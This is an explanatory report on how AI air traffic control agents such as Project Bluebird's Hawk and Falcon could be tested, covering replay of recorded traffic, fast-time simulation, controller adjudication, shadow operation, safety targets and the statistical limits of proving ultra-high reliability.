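# Testing an AI air traffic controller, from recorded traffic to shadow operation

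## What would an AI air traffic controller do, and how could it be tested?

An AI air traffic controller is a computer program that chooses the instructions human controllers now give to aircraft in flight, such as to climb, descend, turn, slow down or call the next controller. Researchers call such a program an agent, whether it follows written rules, searches for a good plan or has learned by trial and error. All three kinds exist in simulators, but none is known to have authority over real airliners. Before giving an agent that authority, or even letting it suggest instructions to a human controller, the people responsible would want evidence that it is safe. Four kinds of test can supply some of that evidence: replaying recorded traffic, simulating many traffic situations at high speed, asking experienced controllers to judge the agent's work, and running the agent on live data while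 humans keep control.

### The controller's task

Tower and approach controllers handle aircraft at and near airports. En route controllers, the subject here, handle them through climb, cruise and descent. They divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of airspace each managed by one controller or a small team. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the London Area Control Centre has 32 basic sectors and combines them to balance the workload, usually into 5 to 15 open sectors. One tactical controller normally runs each combined sector, often with a planning controller in support.

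The tactical controller works by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions to a particular aircraft. There are only a few types. The controller can clear an aircraft to fly direct to a named point, take up a heading, climb or descend to a level (immediately or by a given point), change its speed or rate of climb, or switch to the next sector's radio frequency. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) uses headings in steps of 5 degrees and 20 usable levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. That gives 72 headings and 1,440 combinations of heading and level for one aircraft, and about two million for a pair, without counting speed or timing.

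Neighbouring sectors constrain a controller's choices. For each aircraft passing between them, two sectors agree a coordination, which sets the level, the point and the approximate time at which one will hand it to the other. A controller who keeps all the aircraft safely apart but hands one over 4,000 feet too low creates a problem for the next controller.

An air traffic controller, human or AI, works with good but incomplete information. Radar gives an aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every six seconds, in which time an aircraft at 480 knots covers 0.8 of a nautical mile. The flight plan gives the aircraft's type, its route and the level the airline wants. Forecasts only estimate the wind the aircraft will meet. Nobody on the ground knows exactly how heavy the aircraft is, how fast it will climb, what speed the crew will settle on, or how long the pilot will take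 to act on an instruction. Richard Cannon, Project Bluebird's lead researcher at NATS, described the agents' work as "decision making with uncertainty", as Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America*.

### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring that they stay apart

The separation minima are the smallest distances the rules permit between aircraft. In the training course used for the trials in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the minima are 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Only one is required, so two aircraft may pass directly over one another with 1,000 feet between them, or fly at the same level 6 miles apart. A loss of separation occurs only when both distances fall short at the same time. It is not a collision, but two airliners meeting head-on at 480 knots each would close a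 5-mile gap in under 20 seconds.

Controllers learn a stricter habit than keeping aircraft these distances apart. They try to issue clearances that will keep the aircraft separated even if they never speak to the pilots again. Carvell and colleagues illustrate this with two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666, and invented figures make their example easier to follow.

Say BAW123 is at 30,000 feet and wants 34,000. AEU666 is level at 32,000 on a crossing track, and in four minutes the two will be less than 5 miles apart. The controller could clear BAW123 straight up to 34,000. Normally it would climb at 2,000 feet a minute and pass 33,000 after a minute and a half, putting it 1,000 feet above AEU666 and still climbing long before the tracks come together. But if the crew takes a minute to respond and the aircraft, heavy with fuel, climbs at 800 feet a minute, after four minutes it will have reached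 only 32,400 feet, 400 feet above AEU666 and less than 5 miles away. The controller might notice in time and turn one of them, but could do nothing if the radio were blocked.

The alternative is to clear BAW123 only to 31,000 feet. If it climbs slowly, it is further below AEU666. If it hears nothing more from the controller, it levels off 1,000 feet beneath AEU666 and stays there. Once the tracks have crossed and the aircraft are safely apart sideways, the controller clears the rest of the climb. Controllers call this ensured separation. It requires a second radio call and keeps BAW123 at a less efficient level for a few minutes, so a good controller will often look for something better, such as turning AEU666 to pass behind so that BAW123 can climb without stopping.

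A test that only counted losses of separation would score both clearances the same on the normal day. Kent and colleagues have tried to turn the principle into a calculation. Before their agent, Mallard, commits to a plan, it simulates up to the next hour of traffic under the expected wind and other winds, with pilots who respond promptly or late, and with a 15-minute radio failure in which every aircraft continues on its last clearance. It accepts the plan only if the aircraft stay separated in every simulation. Mallard is still an early design that has been tried on a small number of simple exercises, and even a mature version would cover only the scenarios that someone thought to simulate.

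### Prediction, advice and decision

People use "AI in air traffic control" to describe software that does very different jobs, and these jobs require very different evidence.

Predictive tools forecast where aircraft will be, which pairs may come too close, or how busy a sector will get. The human decides what to do about it. Such tools are in daily use, and many don't use machine learning. Kent and colleagues give iFACTS at NATS and the User Request Evaluation Tool in the United States as examples. Machine learning has mostly been used for tasks away from the radar screen. *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, mentions demand forecasting and the analysis of past incidents.

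Advisory tools go further and propose an action, which a person accepts or refuses. The newest large example is SMART, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started using around Washington in September 2026 (FedScoop, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). It makes suggestions about routes and schedules, which staff review. The supplier's chief executive stressed in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that controllers still keep aircraft separated.

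In this report, an agent is a program that chooses which clearance to give which aircraft, and when. Whether it may send that clearance to the pilot is a separate decision. The same program could instead suggest clearances to a human controller. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a possible use for Bluebird's agents. The quality of the agent's choices would still matter, because a busy controller may not catch a bad suggestion.

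As far as the published work shows, no agent of this kind is in operational use. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no operational system anywhere automates the controller's decision, and that the tools in service flag conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. They named Eurocontrol's ARGOS as the closest system. It is a prototype that relies on hand-made heuristics and had not entered operation. The agents that Procter and colleagues described later that year still controlled a simulated sector. SMART, which the FAA has launched, helps the managers who plan traffic flows and does not make the tactical controller's decisions.

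### Project Bluebird, Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, which runs en route control over the United Kingdom, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the University of Exeter. NATS and UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, pay for it, and NATS says the team has more than 40 experts. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's core goal as an environment for training and testing agents.

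According to Karp and Iannotta, the project's researchers want to see how close they can get to an autonomous controller, then step back to uses that a regulator might accept sooner, such as decision support. Marc Thomas of NATS told them that aiming for autonomy also gives regulators a reason to start considering rules for more automation, which they might otherwise never do. By the start of 2026 the project had produced five agents that Pepper and colleagues call mature. One of them learned its policy by reinforcement learning, practising in simulation and receiving a numerical reward for good results. Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which optimises, are the best documented.

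The developers built Hawk from long interviews with controllers, discussions with instructors and the NATS training materials. It works through a decision tree, a fixed series of questions about the traffic whose answers lead to an action. Hawk first applies rules for safety and resolving conflicts, then rules meant to shorten each aircraft's route and reduce the time it spends below its cruising level. It treats another aircraft as relevant to a given one if the two risk losing separation. Faced with BAW123 and AEU666, an agent like this would find the conflict and apply a stock solution, such as a safe intermediate level or a pair of headings that keep the two apart while one climbs past the other. Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance, as Procter and colleagues explain, although a controller who reviews its clearances may find them consistent with a plan.

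Falcon starts by planning each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points, each with a level attached. It adjusts these plans using CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws a batch of candidate plans at random, scores them, shifts and reshapes the distribution it draws from so that the next batch resembles the better candidates, and repeats. A good plan keeps aircraft apart, meets the agreed exit conditions and wastes little distance or fuel. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first searches for its most efficient plan and identifies which other aircraft affect it. It then adds the aircraft that affect those, and so on, and optimises the whole group together. Falcon derives clearances from the finished plans. For BAW123, it might change AEU666's route by a few degrees and let the climb continue, if that scored better overall.

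These designs tend to fail in different ways. Kent and colleagues argue that a reactive rule-based agent relies on a standard manoeuvre being safe whenever the geometry looks standard, so in dense traffic it may solve one conflict and create a worse one further on. An optimiser can plan further ahead, but it accounts only for what somebody has written into its score. Controllers like tidy headings and familiar flows, which are hard to express as numbers, so a mathematically good plan may look erratic to the person supervising it. A learned agent's choice of clearance is even harder to explain. A test programme that suited only one of these designs would therefore be a poor basis for comparing them.

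### Four kinds of test

Replay, or backtesting, uses recorded traffic. NATS holds records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, with the clearances its controllers issued. A researcher can stop the record at any moment, give the agent the information the controller had, and judge whether the agent's choice would have been as sound as the controller's. The comparison is straightforward in an open-loop test, where the agent only comments and the recorded aircraft fly on as they did. Once the agent turns an aircraft that actually flew straight ahead, the record can't show what would have happened next. A simulator then has to take over, with aircraft that obey the agent, and the test becomes closed-loop.

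Fast-time simulation replaces recorded traffic with a larger quantity of simulated traffic. Because no human takes part, the simulation can run as fast as the computer allows. Bluebird's digital twin, a simulator of London's en route airspace built from operational data, runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed. At that rate, half an hour of traffic takes about 36 seconds, and one copy of the program could run some 2,400 half-hours in a day. Researchers can vary the density, the weather and the geometry of the conflicts, and measure how often the agent goes wrong and in what sort of traffic. The results apply to real aircraft only to the extent that the simulated ones climb, turn and respond like them.

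In adjudication, qualified controllers or instructors grade the agent's work. Carvell and colleagues did this with the exercises and marking scheme that NATS uses for its own trainees. Adjudication tests whether a professional would accept the work as good controlling, and it can reveal faults that counting events would miss. For example, the assessors rated both Hawk and Falcon unsatisfactory on safety in exercises with no loss of separation. But expert time is scarce, and three half-hour exercises per agent provide little evidence about rare events.

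In shadow operation, the agent receives the same live data as the controllers, but its clearances are not sent to pilots. This tests whether it can cope with late or incomplete data and with situations nobody selected for a test. Bluebird planned such a trial for 2026. Karp and Iannotta describe a one-way flow of data out of the London control centre, with the agent instructing digital copies of the aircraft inside the twin and researchers comparing the results with what the human controllers did. The traffic under the agent's control is still simulated once its choices differ from the controllers', and the trial cannot show how real pilots would respond to its clearances.

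### Precedents for testing in stages

For decades, air traffic researchers have moved new tools from cheap tests to expensive ones. Europe has a formal method for this, the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, developed it with research partners in the mid-2000s. According to the trade publisher ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022), the motive was that too few research ideas were reaching operation, partly because projects did not give decision-makers clear information. *The "European" Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM)* (Borkenhagen, Makins and Valmorisco, 2006) describes the method as a "standard" for all European research projects in the field.

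The method divides an idea's development into numbered stages of maturity. V1 is for defining the scope, V2 for testing feasibility, and V3 for pre-industrial development, after which industry can build the product. Evidence from one stage supports the decision to start the next. Fast-time simulation suits the early work, when designs still change and mistakes have minor consequences. Real-time simulation adds human controllers working at normal speed. Shadow-mode trials need a prototype good enough to connect to operational data. Live trials come last, with controllers using the tool on real traffic.

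Projects in SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, have used these techniques. One SESAR 2020 validation report describes how trials and a fast-time simulation brought a single concept to V2. EUROCONTROL (2022) described a real-time simulation, with a live link to an Airbus A330 cockpit simulator, that left every feature of the concept at V2 and some partly at V3. In May 2019 the SESAR Joint Undertaking ran a shadow-mode exercise across sites in Prague, Friedrichshafen and Brétigny. It concerned flight planning, where minutes or hours are available, so it is a precedent for shadow-mode testing but a weak one for tactical control.

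According to ATC Network, E-OCVM has mostly been used for concepts that improve procedures or give people computer aids in their existing roles. It adds that the benefits of a learning system may vary after deployment with its length of service and the quality of its data. The European Union has funded research into the method's future, and CORDIS lists a call for a critical review of it. The order of the stages is worth keeping, but it is not yet settled what evidence should be required to pass each one when software takes over the decision itself.

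Some of that evidence concerns verification and some concerns validation, which engineers treat as distinct. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether it also does the job people need in the conditions where they will use it. Suppose a specification required only that the agent keep aircraft outside the separation minima under predicted conditions. Software that cleared BAW123 straight up to 34,000 feet could pass verification, but it ought to fail validation because the specification left out the slow climb and the blocked radio.

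An assurance case organizes such findings into a structured argument. It starts from a top claim about a system, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each, along with the assumptions that evidence depends on. For an agent, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe in a named sector. A smaller claim might be that it ensures separation when aircraft climb slowly. The evidence would be fast-time results and instructors' reports, and the stated assumption would be that slow climbs in the simulator resemble real ones. If somebody later finds the assumption false, everyone can see which claims are no longer supported.

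Bluebird has written an assurance case in this form for its digital twin, but not for the agents. Pepper and colleagues say it remains unclear whether regulators should assure the twin and agent separately or together, because the two may behave unexpectedly in combination. An agent trained in a simulator can learn the simulator's quirks, and would then look safer in simulation than it would be with real aircraft.

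## How safe must it be, and could a live trial alone prove it?

An assurance case that an agent is "acceptably safe" needs a standard to measure the agent against. Air traffic management (ATM) often uses a target level of safety, which is the most that the air traffic system may add to the accident rate. Existing targets are so strict that no trial of practical length could show that an agent meets them.

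### The existing targets

The best-known European figure is 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, about one in every 65 million flight hours. It comes from EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), usually called ESARR 4, and covers commercial flights in the states of the European Civil Aviation Conference. Only accidents with a direct ATM contribution count, meaning that some ATM event was in the chain of causes and the accident would not have happened without it. They include mid-air collisions, collisions between aircraft on the ground, and flights into terrain.

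The ESARR 4 target is strict even for aviation. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 25 accidents from all causes to scheduled commercial aircraft over 5.7 tonnes in its European region in 2025, or 2.70 per million departures. Restated per flight, the target allows 0.023 accidents with a direct ATM contribution per million flights. At 2025 traffic levels, that would be about one every five years across the whole region.

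The target is based on past accidents. In EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima*, the analyst takes the yearly number of past accidents, estimates the share to which ATM directly contributed, and divides the result by the flight hours expected in future, so the target tightens as traffic grows. The SESAR Joint Undertaking aims for no increase in yearly fatal accidents with an ATM contribution, however much traffic grows. If traffic doubles, the permitted rate per flight hour therefore halves.

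ESARR 4 may no longer apply. Seychell's *Quick Brief* (2018–2019) explains that from January 2020 a new European regulation, 2017/373, stopped requiring the standard severity scheme and replaced fixed safety objectives with "safety criteria", which the provider works out for each change. But SKYbrary's *Quantitative Safety Levels* (2024) still describes 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ as the figure European states and providers use to define their own targets. It is best read as a benchmark that a regulator would recognise, not as a pass mark for one piece of software, because it covers the whole ATM system. Somebody would have to decide what share of it to allocate to an agent in one en route sector. If the share were a tenth, every test duration below would be ten times longer.

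ICAO's narrower target for en-route collisions is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension. The vertical part matters most between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) covers the use of 1,000-foot spacing. Half of the vertical allowance is for technical height-keeping errors, such as a faulty altimeter. As far as the published documents show, this target still applies. A standards catalogue lists the 2012 edition as current, and ICAO requires its regions to check their vertical collision risk against it periodically. ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008), written for Africa and the Indian Ocean, adds that this check alone is not enough to demonstrate safety.

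### What an accident-free trial would prove

Suppose a regulator gave an agent authority over a real sector and it ran for n flight hours without an accident. How high could its true accident rate still be? If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the value of λ that makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

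By the statistical rule of three, an agent with an accident rate above 3/n per hour would have less than a 5% chance of completing n hours without an accident.

To get the bound down to 1.55 × 10⁻⁸, n must be about 194 million flight hours. A sector that holds ten aircraft on average accumulates ten flight hours every hour, or 87,600 a year, so the trial would take about 2,200 years. A single accident, which could be bad luck, would extend it to about 3,500 years. Running the trial in 15 such sectors at once, about as many as London opens at its busiest, would still take nearly 150 years.

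Running the agent around the clock in one sector for six weeks gives 10,080 flight hours. If no accident happens in that time, the upper bound on the accident rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, some 19,000 times higher than the target. An agent a thousand times more dangerous than the target allows would have about an 86% chance of finishing the six weeks without an accident.

The sum also assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, made this point about self-driving cars in a mailing-list exchange quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). If the developers retrain the agent halfway through the trial, they cannot simply add the earlier hours to the later ones.

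The trial would also have to use real flights with passengers. In shadow operation, the agent's clearances are not sent to aircraft, so it cannot cause an accident, and six weeks without one provides no evidence about its accident rate.

### Counting losses of separation instead

Losses of separation are much more common than accidents, so a trial could measure their rate sooner. If human controllers had one per 10,000 flight hours (an illustrative figure), an agent would need 30,000 flight hours without one to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse. The ten-aircraft sector would accumulate those hours in four months.

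| Event | Rate to rule out, per flight hour | Event-free flight hours needed | Time in one ten-aircraft sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of separation (assumed rate) | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 4 months |
| Loss of separation (lower assumed rate) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
| Accident with direct ATM contribution | 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ | 194 million | 2,200 years |
| Fatal accident, vertical dimension | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 million | 6,800 years |

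Even at the higher assumed rate, six weeks is too short. An agent exactly as good as the humans would have about one loss of separation in that time, and a little over a one-in-three chance of having none. The four-month test is too strict, because the same agent deserves to pass but would do so only one time in twenty. A fairer test would run for longer and tolerate a few losses of separation.

The European guidance in EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2017/001/R* (2017) lets providers use a "proxy" in place of accident risk under certain conditions. There must be a justifiable causal link by which more of the proxy leads to more accidents. The provider must also be able to measure the proxy with adequate certainty and treat it independently of any others in use. One example is the time a tower controller spends looking down instead of out of the window. More head-down time is known to raise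 the risk, but nobody knows by how much, so a provider can require that it not rise significantly but can't convert it into an accident rate.

Losses of separation have the same limitation. To turn a count of them into an accident rate, an analyst must know how often a loss of separation becomes an accident. At the higher assumed rate, the ESARR 4 target allows at most one accident in about 6,500 losses of separation. Historical records might supply this fraction for human controllers, but it applies to an agent only if the agent's losses of separation are as easy to recover from.

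An agent that has fewer losses of separation than human controllers may still be less safe. EUROCONTROL grades the severity of these events by how much separation was lost and whether the crew or controller had the situation under control. Suppose human controllers have ten in a year, nearly all at more than 4 miles with a corrective turn already under way. The agent has two, both nearly head-on, because it misjudged a climb and didn't detect the conflict. The agent's risk is quite possibly higher despite the lower count. A trial would need to record how close the aircraft came, how fast they were closing and whether the agent was already acting to resolve the conflict.

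Infringements must also be counted the same way in the trial and in the historical records. Software can log every infringement in a trial, but some historical records depend on people reporting their own mistakes, and EASA lists under-reporting as a source of uncertainty in risk analysis. A count of lost separations also doesn't cover every way an accident can happen, since an agent could keep all its aircraft 10 miles apart and still send one into a thunderstorm.

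Collision risk is easier to estimate from height-keeping errors than from an agent's misjudgements. Analysts assessing vertical collision risk use ICAO's indicator *Large height deviation (LHD) in RVSM airspace*, which counts aircraft that overshoot their level by more than 300 feet. Whether such an error leads to a collision depends mostly on geometry and traffic density. After an agent's misjudgement, it also depends on what the agent does next.

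### The limits that software engineers found

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, reached the same conclusion about critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement did not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli estimated from the failure records of six programs that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

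Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that someone who starts with no knowledge of a system and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing should put its chance of surviving a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after six weeks without a failure, the observer should give the system only a 50% chance of running another six weeks without one.

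They also found that debugging has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, testing time rose almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later testing has to find the ones that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they saw to gain confidence that it hadn't was another long run without failure.

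Self-driving cars raise the same problem at a higher accident rate. According to the trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a benchmark rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, which again follows the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries, and that some demonstrations would need hundreds of billions of miles. Car developers can build up mileage faster by adding cars, but an air traffic provider has a limited number of sectors in which to run trials.

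### Ways around the limit

Butler and Finelli considered testing faster than real time. If their one-in-a-billion system received one input an hour and each test took a tenth of a second, it would need 32 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. They thought this approach was of little use for flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second and cannot be slowed down.

Air traffic control is more promising. At 50 times real speed, one copy of Bluebird's digital twin would simulate 2,200 years of a sector's traffic in 44 years, and a thousand copies would need 16 days, provided the agent could choose its clearances that fast. Computing time would no longer be the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that other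 doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the test harness, which runs the tests, and the oracle, which decides whether each result is correct. For an agent, 194 million simulated hours would put a bound on accidents among simulated aircraft. If real crews sometimes misread a clearance in a way that simulated crews never do, the bound would not cover the resulting accidents. Rare-event methods, which steer a simulation towards dangerous encounters, save computing time but do not remove this doubt.

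Another reply is that nobody starts from ignorance, since developers know how they built the agent and have learned something about it from earlier tests. This helps, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that the conclusion then depends heavily on the starting belief. An observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours already. A good record with the same development method adds less than one might hope. After n successes in n projects, and with no other knowledge, the expected chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is six in seven after five projects, but n is zero for agents with authority over real airliners.

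A provider could instead limit what the agent may do, so that it need not be as reliable. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the same difficulty, that testing cannot demonstrate failure rates low enough for systems like avionics. But the agent's own failure rate can be higher than the accident target if something else catches its mistakes. Suppose the agent issues one unsafe clearance per 1,000 flight hours, a separate checking program misses one in 1,000 of those, and one in 65 of the missed clearances leads to an accident. The accident rate is then about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, just inside the ESARR 4 figure. A trial in the ten-aircraft sector could test the agent's rate of unsafe clearances in under two weeks.

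Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. If the agent's trajectory prediction is wrong about a slow climb, a checker that uses the same prediction will be wrong about it too. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal the dependence.

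Limiting the agent's role is still the most practical of these replies, and European guidance allows for it. If a provider cannot judge with acceptable certainty whether a risk meets its criterion, EASA advises it to constrain the risk and manage it over the long term. For an agent, that could mean restricting it to quiet sectors, capping the number of aircraft it handles, or requiring a controller to approve each clearance. Littlewood and Strigini likewise suggested less stringent requirements for some systems early in their working lives. They added that this makes the decision a social and political one about acceptable risk, but they preferred that to claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

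## What can replaying recorded traffic and clearances show?

Replay takes the least effort of the four tests, because the traffic is already recorded and no controller has to take part. It can quickly show whether an agent makes sensible choices in ordinary traffic, and whether a new version is worse than the last one. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen with the agent in charge, because the recorded aircraft were following the original controllers' instructions.

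### What a recording holds and what it leaves out

Pepper and colleagues describe Bluebird's digital twin, which uses records from several systems. One combines data from different kinds of radar with the positions that aircraft broadcast, and for some aircraft it also includes the level the crew have selected. NATS's en route control system supplies time-stamped flight plans, clearances, coordinations and sector openings.

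The twin needs two versions of the wind. Controllers work from Met Office forecasts, which arrive every three hours, but aircraft fly through the actual wind, which researchers later estimate for each hour from a European dataset that combines observations with a weather model. The twin uses this estimate to move the aircraft but gives the agent only the forecast, because the estimate contains information no controller had on the day.

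None of these records includes the controller's reasons. Suppose a controller keeps BAW123 at 31,000 feet although the sky above looks empty. A colleague in the next sector may have phoned to say he was too busy to take the aircraft any higher. Or the controller may have considered a turn and rejected it because of something a pilot had just said. The recording shows only that the aircraft stayed at 31,000 feet. An agent that lets it climb will appear to have made a worse choice only because it didn't have the information from the phone call.

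The recorded clearances can be wrong, because the system stores what the controller typed and the pilot acts on what the controller said. Paielli's *Tactical Conflict Resolution using Vertical Maneuvers in Enroute Airspace* gives examples from American losses of separation. One controller typed 19,000 feet for a climbing aircraft and seven seconds later cleared it aloud to 23,000, although another aircraft was level at 20,000. Another controller cleared an aircraft to 33,000 feet and never typed it in. In a third case, the wrong crew read back a clearance and descended, and the controller didn't notice. Miscommunicated altitudes caused about one in five of the losses of separation that NASA studied. Such errors must be rarer in ordinary traffic, but a replay that relies on the typed entries cannot detect them.

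### Preparing a fair test

The raw records need preparation before anyone can test on them. *Methodology for the generation of air traffic scenarios* describes how an FAA team starts by moving data from differently formatted sources into one set of database tables and removing unwanted flights. Paglione, Oaks and Ryan explain in *Methodology for Evaluating and Regression Testing a Conflict Probe* that the same team also checks that the radar positions are reasonable. For Bluebird's twin, the sector boundaries must match the date of the traffic, because airspace designs change.

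Aligning the clocks is difficult. In Paielli's cases, the controller sometimes typed a clearance ten seconds before speaking it and sometimes a few seconds after, though a gap that short matters little for most purposes. The greater danger is that the recording will reveal the controller's decision to the agent. If the researcher stops the recording just after the controller spoke, BAW123's crew may already have selected 31,000 feet, and the agent will receive that altitude in its data.

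Researchers must also keep the test traffic separate from the traffic they used for training. Two radar pictures six seconds apart are nearly identical, so splitting the data moment by moment would let a learned agent score well from memory. Splitting by whole days is safer, and testing on a block of later days is safer still, since airlines fly the same routes at the same times all week. If the simulator contains a model of aircraft performance that developers fitted to past flights, as Bluebird's does, those flights must also be separate from the test traffic. Once developers have examined and corrected an agent's failures on a test day, that day counts as training data.

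### The open-loop test

In an open-loop test, the program pauses the recording and gives the agent the information the controller had: the positions, flight plans, clearances in force, coordinations and forecast. The agent proposes a clearance or none. The program stores this answer beside what the controller did, then moves to the next radar update, where the traffic continues exactly as recorded.

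The share of moments at which the agent and the controller agree is a poor score. With one update every six seconds, an hour of traffic contains 600 moments. If the controller issued 60 clearances in that hour, each at a different update, an agent that issued none would agree 90% of the time.

Counting only the moments when the controller acted doesn't fix the score. For example, BAW123, climbing from 30,000 feet to 34,000, conflicts with AEU666, crossing level at 32,000. In the recording, the controller stops the climb at 31,000. The agent instead turns AEU666 to pass well behind BAW123, and clears BAW123 to 34,000 once the turn has taken effect. Both solutions are sound, and a controller might reasonably prefer either, but the agent scores zero. It would also score zero for the dangerous mistake of clearing BAW123 up through AEU666's level without turning either aircraft, so the score is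 of little use in a safety argument.

An agent can also score well on agreement by copying controllers' bad decisions. Paielli reports that about 43% of the losses of separation in NASA's earlier study followed directly from an altitude clearance the controller had issued. An agent that issued the same clearances would have matched the controllers perfectly on those decisions.

The comparison is more useful as a filter. A program can predict where each clearance would lead and flag those that look unsafe, and controllers can examine a sample of the rest. Controllers will disagree with one another about some clearances, so perfect agreement isn't the right target. But a few hours of replayed traffic will reveal an agent that repeatedly ignores coordinations or climbs aircraft through occupied levels, before anyone has spent money on a better test.

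### After the first different clearance

Suppose the agent has chosen to turn AEU666. At the next update in the recording, AEU666 is still flying straight and BAW123 is on its way to 31,000 feet. The program can reasonably ask the agent what it would do in this new situation, but the recording contains no further evidence about the first choice. It doesn't show whether the turn would have been large enough or taken AEU666 towards a third aircraft, or whether the agent would have put AEU666 back on its route afterwards.

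Even a very agreeable agent reaches this point quickly. If it matches the controller on 95% of decisions, and each decision is independent of the others, its chance of matching on 36 in a row is

0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.16.

The AI controller will more likely than not depart from the recording by the fourteenth decision. To have a 95% chance of matching the recording on all 36 decisions, it would need a 99.86% chance of matching on each one. Real disagreements probably cluster in difficult traffic, which would change these figures, but long stretches of agreement will still be uncommon.

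A closed-loop test lets the agent's choice take effect. In Bluebird's twin, the researcher marks one or more sectors as simulated, and everything outside them follows the recording. When an aircraft comes under the control of a simulated sector, the twin stops copying its positions from the recording and calculates new ones from the agent's clearances, the aircraft's performance and the wind. The aircraft stays simulated until it leaves the airspace. A simple simulated pilot delays each instruction by a realistic time, and researchers can set it to misunderstand some instructions.

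This arrangement gives the agent a realistic problem, since the traffic arrives when and where it did on the day. It is less realistic at the sector's edges. If the agent hands over BAW123 two minutes late, the recorded aircraft in the next sector still follow their recorded paths. A real controller there would have moved one of them, or phoned to ask for a different level. When a simulated aircraft and a recorded one come too close, it is therefore hard to know how far the agent is responsible. Putting people in control of the neighbouring sectors, which the twin allows, would avoid this problem but take up their time.

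Researchers also have to choose what to compare the result with. If the agent's aircraft fly 2% fewer miles than the recorded ones did, the agent may have found better routes, or the simulated aircraft may turn more neatly than real ones. To help tell which, researchers can also run the controller's recorded clearances through the simulator and compare the agent's result with that run. The twin can do this, but the comparison is a little unfair to the controller, who was reacting to how the real aircraft climbed. If the simulated BAW123 climbs more slowly than the real one, a clearance that was safe on the day may cause a conflict in the rerun, and the controller isn't there to fix it. Both comparisons depend on how accurately the simulated aircraft fly, which the next section covers.

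### Nine language models and one recorded flight

An experiment on a different kind of agent shows the effect of an agent's own history. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) asked nine general-purpose language models, the programs behind chatbots, to answer a pilot's radio calls. They transcribed the conversation from a Cessna's sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, which had 36 turns, each with a pilot's transmission and the controller's reply.

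A model received the pilot's words one turn at a time and replied as the controller. The researchers wrote five prompts (sets of instructions), ranging from a few lines assigning the role to a long script. Half the conversations also included the transcript of a different flight as an example. In half of all conversations, the model could see its own earlier replies, while in the rest the researchers replaced those replies with what the real controller had said. They ran every combination three times, producing 540 conversations (9 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3) and 19,440 replies.

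The version with the true history is an open-loop test. The version with the model's own history is only half closed, because the model's mistakes stay in its history while the pilot's replies still come from the transcript. The pilot may therefore read back a clearance that the model never gave. A real pilot would have asked what was going on, so Ghazanfari and colleagues think their setup understates the effect of early errors.

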